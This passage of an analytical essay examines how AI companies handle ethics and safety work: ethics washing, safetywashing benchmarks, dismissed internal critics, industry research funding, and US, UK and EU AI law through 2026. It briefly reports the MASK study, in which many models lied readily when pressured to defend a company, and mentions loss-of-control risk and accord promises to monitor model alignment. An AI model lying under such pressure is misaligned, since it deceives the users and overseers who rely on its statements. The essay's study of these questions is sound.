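Shakeel Hashim suspected Clegg of stoking a quarrel among supporters of regulation. Meta's lobbying suggests a simpler motive: the company wanted fewer duties for its models and found it useful to talk about present harms when making that request. Corporate Europe Observatory makes the opposite accusation about the same negotiations, saying that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future. Different companies could have been doing these things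 at the same time.

### Principles, boards and teams

Ethics washing means using ethics principles, boards or teams to improve a company's reputation or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. It tends to go like this:

1. After a scandal, the company publishes principles such as fairness and accountability. They are vague, and nobody outside the company can enforce them.
2. It appoints a board of respected people who can give advice but cannot stop a product.
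3. It hires a team to put the principles into practice by writing guidelines and reviewing products.
4. When the team's advice would delay something profitable, managers overrule it. The company still mentions the principles, the board and the team when lawmakers propose binding rules.

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, writes in Public Seminar that DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board when Google negotiated to buy the British AI company. Google revealed little about the board, but a leak named Nick Bostrom as a member, so Asaro infers that it mostly discussed superintelligence. If so, one of the industry's first ethics boards worked mainly on what people now call AI safety. Asaro doubts the board ever discussed Google's main business, which was using personal data to target advertisements. He calls longtermism a form of ethics washing, because it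 directs attention to problems that hardly affect what companies sell now.

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The principles ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Google promised not to renew the Maven contract, though it kept working on the project for some time. In 2019 it announced an outside advisory council, then dissolved the council just over a week later, after employees objected to one member. In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build weapons from its principles.

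This is a poor record, but the principles may have had some effect while they lasted. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications. The accusation of ethics washing depends on what a company would have done without its principles, which outsiders seldom know. Surveys suggest that the usual effect is small. Vakkuri and colleagues surveyed 211 software companies and concluded in 2020 that ethics guidelines had made no notable difference to how they worked.

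Outside pressure has worked better. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three face-analysis programs from the 2018 audit, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. All five companies could have found the problem themselves, but the three that improved were the ones the researchers had publicly named.

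### Does ethics work make money?

James Steinhoff, who studies the political economy of the AI industry, thinks the accusation of ethics washing is correct but incomplete. Studies of greenwashing, the environmental equivalent, suggest that the public is not easily fooled. If ethics work were only a show, companies would get little for their money. Steinhoff argued in 2023 that companies also use this work to improve their products and business processes.

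He borrows a theory from the economist Cecilia Rikap. In her account, a dominant company can steer research by people it does not employ, because it controls funding, data and which problems count as interesting. It then turns the results into products and keeps most of the profit. Rikap calls this arrangement a subordinated innovation network. By 2019, Google had published papers with 3,397 other organisations, but it shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications.

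Steinhoff thinks AI ethics has become one. Suppose a company starts collecting a new kind of personal data and people object. Researchers at universities, start-ups and charities respond with consent forms, fairness tests and documentation standards. The company adopts the ones that calm the objections and keeps collecting the data. The researchers may sincerely oppose the company, but those who want grants and jobs will tend to propose remedies it can afford. In Steinhoff's view no remedy can go further, because a company that put ethics ahead of profit would lose to competitors that did not. He points out that Karl Marx and the free-market economist Milton Friedman agreed on this.

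The theory explains why corporate ethics work favours technical fixes. But Steinhoff himself says that it needs empirical testing, and the patent figures cover Google's research in general, not its ethics research. His main examples also count against the theory, because companies do not usually abandon work that they find profitable. OpenAI's competitors did not adopt its gradual 2019 release of the GPT-2 model as a standard, and Microsoft abolished an ethics team in 2023. Competition also does not make every improvement impossible, since a law that fines all competitors equally would make the ethical choice cheaper.

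Steinhoff's theory may fit safety research better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human preferences. This was real alignment research, intended partly as a step towards controlling more advanced systems. Five years later the same approach helped turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and became one of the industry's most successful products.

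### When a better model counts as a safer one

That overlap lets companies present ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. A company might train a larger model that gives fewer wrong answers on a truthfulness test, then announce that its models have become safer. The improvement on the test would be real, but any larger model would probably have shown it.

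Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common such tests are. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, so the criticism came from within the safety field. They gave a set of language models a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted average of the scores that best captured the differences between models, and took this as each model's capabilities score. For the 26 chat models, it accounted for 71% of the variation.

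Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Spearman's correlation does this with the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, two of the gaps are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value near 1 means that the safety test mostly measures general ability. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. They scored every test so that a higher result meant a safer model:

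| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
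| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general ability, including tests of alignment with human preferences. Most tests of bias did not, so progress on the measures closest to AI ethics was harder to fake with a bigger model. The exceptions included a version of the bias test BBQ that gives the model enough context to work out the answer. Its designers meant it only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

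Ren and colleagues do not claim that companies always mislead on purpose. Researchers can also describe capability work as safety to win a grant, and people may assume that anything from a safety team must be about safety. A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good, since a test with random results would have one too. And if a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. But improvements that ordinary development will deliver anyway don't need a special safety budget.

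The choice of models probably made some correlations look stronger. The researchers tested tiny models alongside ones more than a hundred times larger, and across that range the large models will do better on nearly any test that requires understanding. The few most capable models have similar general abilities, so among them the same test might measure real differences in safety. The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks the researchers happened to include.

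In March 2025 Ren and others followed up with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It uses a neutrally worded question to establish what a model treats as true, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many models that did well on older truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure, so a company that had used those tests to show its models were honest would have been wrong.

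### What happened to the critics inside

Companies also employ people whose job is to find such problems. The best-known dispute is between Google and Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 both women helped write the paper "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

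In November of that year, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. On 2 December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, wrote that Gebru had sent the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that its diversity efforts were pointless. Some of those colleagues answered that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, and thousands of employees and academics signed a letter of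 protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, saying she had copied confidential files. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

Papers are often criticized for omitting relevant research, and authors normally respond by adding references. Google's demand that the paper be withdrawn was a much stronger response. But the email gave Google a second reason to want Gebru to leave, so it is impossible to say how much the paper alone contributed to her departure.

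Microsoft's Ethics and Society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven by late 2022. A vice-president, John Montgomery, told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members. The team had recently warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy, and said it was spending more on such work overall.

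Later that year, Meta said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team, which worked on privacy, fairness and accountability. Within weeks it had broken up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

OpenAI also disbanded teams that worked on safety. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI disbanded another team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more advanced AI.

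People continued to leave OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, for various reasons. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025 and warned in a farewell message that his research team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI broke up its small mission alignment team in February 2026. That month Mrinank Sharma, who had built Anthropic's safeguards research team, left the field, warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloe Bakalar, left abruptly in July, according to TheWrap, which does not report her reasons. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September.

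Neither ethics nor safety fared better than the other, which suggests that companies were not objecting to a particular subject. Most of the earlier cases involved work that could cost the company money. Gebru's paper questioned a technology that Google was building into its main product, Microsoft's team could have slowed a release, and OpenAI had promised Superalignment an enormous amount of computing power. The same companies kept work that cost less or was more useful to them. Microsoft kept the people who wrote its policies, and OpenAI went on training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which customers want.

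This explanation is plausible, but the cases are a biased sample, since reporters write about teams that close and seldom about teams that carry on. Some of the closures also had other causes. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs in 2023. Sutskever had voted that November to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and whatever he worked on, he would have had trouble staying after Altman returned. Sharma and Bakalar resigned rather than being dismissed, and their resignations are not evidence that anyone silenced them.

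Anthropic's reaction to Coxon's resignation fits the explanation based on cost. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low. Few companies in other industries would let a senior employee give such warnings, but Anthropic's chief executive had been saying similar things for years. The company's tolerance would be tested more if an employee told customers that the model on sale today was unfit for their purposes.

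### Who pays for the research?

Companies also influence people outside their own staff. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies had funded research to make themselves look responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer scientists towards convenient questions and find academics who would speak up for them. The Abdallas argued that large technology companies' money could serve the same four purposes.

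Researchers looked up the funding of 135 professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto, and found it for 83. Of these, 48 (58%) had received grants or similar awards from large technology companies. The share was the same among professors who had written about AI ethics. Counting internships and past jobs raised the share considerably.

These numbers measure how common company funding is, not how it affects research. Researchers can still criticise the technology of a company that pays them. Several Google employees helped write "Stochastic Parrots", and Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published their audit, which criticised a Microsoft program and two others. The comparison with tobacco is also unfair in one respect, because tobacco companies paid for doubt about a harm that they knew to be real, while most corporate AI research tries to build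 something. The Abdallas worried that researchers drift towards questions that sponsors like, but did not accuse individuals of dishonesty. They suggested moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, which would make it less dependent on company money but also separate it from the people who understand the systems.

Comparing what companies and universities publish is a better way to look for this drift. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The study used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. Each institution got credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of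 the authors.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and neglected bias and what happens after release. They also searched all the papers for words connected with particular risks. Since the universities published more than twice as much, it is fairer to compare how many papers in every thousand dealt with each risk:

| Risk or setting | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
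|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Hospitals and health insurance | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive features | 4 | 4 |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their attention to errors, which drive customers away, as universities did. The share they gave to misinformation, which mostly hurts people who are not their customers, was about a third of the universities' share. Both differences are what one would expect if commercial interests shaped company research. But universities paid no more attention than companies to flattery and addictive features, even though they have no products that depend on keeping users talking. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of the high-risk areas in the search.

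The counts are rough. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Each safety paper was counted under only one subject, so the counts miss work on bias in papers classed as testing. The data also don't support the claim by Strauss and colleagues that only academics now study ethics and bias, because their charts leave out any category with fewer than ten papers. Companies may also study harms without publishing the results, which would protect them from lawsuits.

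Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for the gaps, but counting papers cannot separate these causes, because an engineer who fears extinction and a manager who wants a product that follows instructions better would both fund alignment research. The universities are also not an independent comparison if the Abdallas are right about how many professors have taken company money. Companies' choices spread because other researchers cite their papers far more, with an average of 78 citations for company papers in the collection and 22 for university papers.

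Giving academics more public money would solve only part of the problem. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, a researcher needs months of real conversation records, which the company that runs the chatbot has. Strauss and colleagues propose a system like the one for financial trades, in which approved academics would see samples with private details protected, auditors would see more, and regulators could demand everything. They would also give companies some protection from lawsuits over what the records reveal, since a company that expects to be sued has a good reason not to share them.

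## Which concerns have ended up in law and policy?

Companies' influence over research would matter less if governments dealt with the neglected harms anyway. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini warned that talk of extinction was diverting legislative attention. Governments have since produced many orders, codes and statutes, so anyone can now check her warning against them. Lawmakers neglect most subjects most of the time, so a missing rule on discrimination would not be enough to prove her right. They must also have left it out because they were spending their time on extinction, or because companies used talk of extinction to put them off.

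### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and it covered both sets of concerns. On safety, he used a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used, had to tell the government and share their safety test results. On ethics, he told departments to address discrimination in housing, hiring, public benefits and criminal justice, and to look into privacy and AI's effects on workers. Buolamwini herself called the order comprehensive.

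Both camps had pressed for their parts of the order. Civil rights groups wanted Biden to put into practice the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document his science office had published in 2022. On the safety side, the research institute RAND had helped draft the reporting rules, according to a Politico report that December. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Money from effective altruists probably influenced the order, but the civil rights sections stayed in.

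The safety half of Biden's executive order put a duty on private companies, while much of the ethics half asked officials to write guidance. Presidents have little power to create new duties for landlords and employers by order, which may explain the difference, though a critic could call it crowding out. Biden did use his power over the federal government. In March 2024 his budget office told agencies to check any AI that affected people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using by 1 December any system that did not meet the office's standards.

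Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In April his budget office replaced the rules for agencies. The new rules kept testing and human oversight for the most important uses of AI, but dropped the separate duty to find and reduce discrimination. Both halves of the order ended because Biden was no longer president, regardless of how much attention each had received.

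The British summit at Bletchley Park, held in the same week as Biden's order, fits the critics' case better. Catastrophic risk took up three of its four roundtables on risk. More than 100 unions, charities and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity and complaining that he had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed there mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but the practical results mostly concerned safety: a British AI Safety Institute, a promise by leading companies to let governments test their models before release, and an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

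The organisers had said that national governments were better placed to deal with bias. The British government later weakened one of the main protections against it. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 relaxed the limits on making important decisions about people by computer alone, such as whether to give them a loan. Talk of extinction cannot have been the original cause of this change, because ministers had consulted on the idea in 2021 and put it in a bill in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

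The safety side got far more of ministers' time at the summit than the ethics side did, but neither got legislation out of it. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

### The EU's list of compulsory risks

AI ethics lost more visibly in Brussels. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out how. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but signing makes it easier to show that it is obeying the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Over eight months the experts changed which risks every provider had to assess:

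| Version | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Large-scale discrimination | Other threats to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory | For consideration |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | For consideration |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Compulsory | For consideration | For consideration |
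| Final code, July 2025 | Compulsory | Compulsory if the provider judges it systemic | Compulsory if the provider judges them systemic |

The drafters relied on the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Helping a beginner make a nerve agent takes a very capable model, but much older technology can turn down women's job applications, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did. The Act covers hiring software separately, in its rules for high-risk systems.

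Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, answered that the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias as an example of what these models can cause. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the drafters were rewriting a law Parliament had already passed. Another objection is practical. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on one model, a bias in that model reaches all their applicants at once, and no single employer is well placed to find it.

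The drafters made a partial concession in the final version. A provider must now list the risks its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of them are systemic. It must always treat the four compulsory risks as systemic. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but if it concludes that the risk is not systemic, it doesn't have to do anything more.

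There is a reasonable case that concern about loss of control crowded out concern about discrimination here. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout, although in early 2025 the evidence for it came mainly from theory and laboratory tests, while researchers had been documenting discrimination for years. Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 letters, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. Unlike a television newscast, a list has no fixed length, but each compulsory risk costs companies money, and the Commission needed them to sign. If companies would accept only a few compulsory risks, the two camps were competing for places on the list.

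No public record shows anyone trading one risk for another, though, and companies were lobbying against the code as a whole. Without the alarm about advanced models, there might have been no list for a risk to be dropped from, since the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act's rules on high-risk systems also matter more to a rejected job applicant than the code does. When the Commission proposed postponing those rules in November 2025, it cited competitiveness.

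### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Until then, the institute's work on society could include studying bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had dropped bias from the remit.

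Hardly anyone had accused the institute of policing speech, so that part of the announcement was probably meant for the US government. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation of AI and the use of AI for censorship. Britain and the United States had also refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the researchers there kept most of their work. The institute continued to study loss of control over AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research.

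In the United States, officials dropped the vocabulary of both camps. Wired reported in March 2025 that the standards agency NIST had sent new terms to the outside partners of its AI Safety Institute. They no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", which the earlier terms had asked partners to work on, and instead asked for help in reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

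The centre still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House gave the centre more of this work and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The day before, more than 90 organisations had launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The coalition included unions and consumer groups, according to AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*, and the institute's directors said that Big Tech interests had written the official plan.

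Both camps lost standing in Washington in 2025, but AI ethics lost much more of its agenda. A safety researcher who tested whether models could help someone make pathogens could continue the same work by calling it national security. Relabeling didn't help a researcher who audited software for racial bias, because Trump's officials objected to the subject itself. No minister in either country said the government was dropping work on bias to concentrate on the risk of human extinction.

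### Catastrophe and discrimination in the American states

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most American lawmaking has happened in the states. Three laws or bills on automated decisions and two on frontier models make a useful comparison, because lawmakers considered them at about the same time. This is where they stood in early December 2026:

| Law or bill | Main concern | A strict provision that it or an earlier proposal had | Status |
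|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Outside audits and a way to shut models down | In force since 1 January 2026 without either |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 without the ban |
| California SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Notice before an employer uses such a system | Vetoed in October 2025; a narrower law takes effect in July 2027 |
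| California AB 1018 | Automated decisions about jobs, housing and services | Impact assessments and outside audits | Dead |
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Repealed before it took effect; a disclosure law starts on 1 January 2027 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and it bars them from punishing employees who disclose dangers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated employers' use of AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal.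 AB 1018 had already stalled on 12 September, the day before the legislature adjourned.

Within about a month, California enacted a law on catastrophes that had not happened, while two bills failed that would have covered decisions software was already making. This closely fits the critics' argument. But the year before, Newsom had vetoed a bill on catastrophes and signed several on deepfakes, so he did not consistently favor one camp.

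The bills also differed in how many organizations they covered. SB 53's main duties apply only to the handful of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. AB 1018 would have applied to businesses and government agencies that used automated systems for important decisions, including apartment leases, school admissions and hiring. LAist reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, held it back in 2025 partly to talk to more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) says the technology industry's concerns helped stop it.

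In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against bills addressing both camps' concerns, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. They opposed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk, and an earlier anti-discrimination bill by Bauer-Kahan. Both bills failed that year. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 would be odd if they had wanted a law on catastrophic risk to protect them from one on discrimination.

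The legislators did not behave like rivals either. A union of service workers and the campaign group TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018, and Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) records that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for it in committee. The Assembly had already passed it by 50 votes to 16. In 2026 the two legislators whose bills had failed, Bauer-Kahan (AB 1018) and Jerry McNerney (SB 7), also turned to frontier models. California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes a bill by Bauer-Kahan to create a register of AI auditors, and one by McNerney to approve independent organisations that would assess the risks of large models.

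Newsom said he vetoed SB 7 because it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, though he shared McNerney's concern, as HR Dive reports. His reasons had nothing to do with extinction. State regulators had also dealt with part of the problem. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* points out that they finalised two sets of rules in 2025, one on automated decisions and one on discrimination by AI in employment. People who look only at statutes will miss these. The rules on automated decisions start to apply on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

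McNerney tried again with SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The state's union federation sponsored the bill and the state chamber of commerce led the opposition, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. Under the law, an employer may not rely on software alone to dismiss or discipline somebody. If it relies mainly on software, a person has to check the result against other evidence, such as personnel records, and the worker can ask to see the data. The law is narrower than SB 7, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. It leaves out contractors and hiring, so it would not cover a tool like Amazon's.

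AB 1018 was also narrowed before it failed. In August 2026 Bauer-Kahan removed the impact assessments and outside audits, and limited several duties to cases where somebody had lost out. OCBC, a business group, called the changes meaningful improvements in its bulletin *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), but still opposed the bill because it would have left businesses open to lawsuits. Hospitals opposed it as well, and California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that it never passed the Senate. These groups could object to the paperwork and legal costs without any theory about superintelligence.

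New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, after negotiating changes with legislators, signed a revised version in March 2026. Under the final terms, set out in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must disclose serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Discrimination against women by a hiring program would not meet this definition, however many women it affected.

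On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In May 2024, Colorado passed the country's first broad law on AI, which was aimed at discrimination. It would have required developers and users of systems that influenced decisions on jobs, loans or health care to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open misgivings. Businesses criticized it as unworkable, and legislators postponed it to June 2026.

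Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing it, and the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state's AI law. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) gives this pressure as the likely reason.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). A company must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. These rights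 could help a rejected applicant more directly than an impact assessment would. But a single applicant usually can't tell whether a tool rates women lower in general, and this law no longer requires anyone to check.

Talk of extinction does not explain why Colorado repealed its law on AI discrimination. The state passed the law a year after the extinction statement, and it had no frontier law competing for legislators' time. President Trump's stated objections to such laws were that they threatened American competitiveness and forced developers to take race and sex into account. Critics of the safety field could still point to Musk, who signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, and whose company later sued over the Colorado law.

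In both fields, lawmakers kept duties to disclose and dropped duties to prevent harm. California left out the shutdown mechanism and audits in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, and Colorado dropped its duty of care. Illinois, a partial exception, has since enacted a frontier law that requires outside audits from 2028, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI endorsed that bill after opposing similar ones, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports. The ethics side has had no equivalent success, probably mainly because its laws would affect many more businesses. A frontier law affects only a few companies, and some of them are willing to accept it.

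### What most of the new laws are about

These famous bills are a small part of what states have passed. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks legislation for businesses, found 136 new state laws on AI by late November 2025, out of 1,136 bills:

| Type of law in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 65 |
| Duties on government agencies only | 19 |
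| No duties, such as setting up a study group | 26 |
| Duties on companies that develop or use AI | 26 |

Of the 26 laws that put duties on companies, only SB 53 was about catastrophic risk. The others dealt with matters such as therapy chatbots, health insurers that let software refuse treatment, and landlords who set rents with shared software. New York added a second law on frontier AI that December. These laws suggest that talk of extinction had not taken over the policy agenda in state legislatures.

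One of the 26, California's AB 316, also addresses a complaint from the ethics side. Talia Ringer and others had argued that companies blame their machines for harm. Under AB 316, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Counting laws overstates how much the law addresses present harms, because it gives every law equal weight. Oregon's ban on machines using the title of nurse counts as much as SB 53. Algorithmic discrimination, the central concern of AI ethics research, is almost missing from these laws. No state passed a broad law against it in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. Texas banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. That law would probably not have applied to Amazon's tool, since nobody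 at Amazon had set out to mark women down.

The pattern continued in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state laws on AI by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point a year earlier. His centre at New York University uses its own definition, so his totals don't match MultiState's. Fourteen of the 109 laws dealt with companion chatbots and similar products, and at least six restricted health insurers. On frontier models, Connecticut had protected whistleblowers and Illinois had a bill awaiting signature. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

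So present harms have done well in state law overall, but discrimination has done badly. The reason seems to be political. Republicans and Democrats can both vote to protect teenagers from chatbots that encourage self-harm, but discrimination law divides them. Of the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026, eight had Republican governments and six had Democratic ones. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws criticised Colorado's by name, but listed child safety among the subjects that states could keep regulating. Brennen suspects that this helped steer legislators towards protecting children. If another subject took discrimination's place on the agenda, it is far more likely to have been chatbots than extinction.

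### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed SB 947, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

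Each signatory promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
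3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

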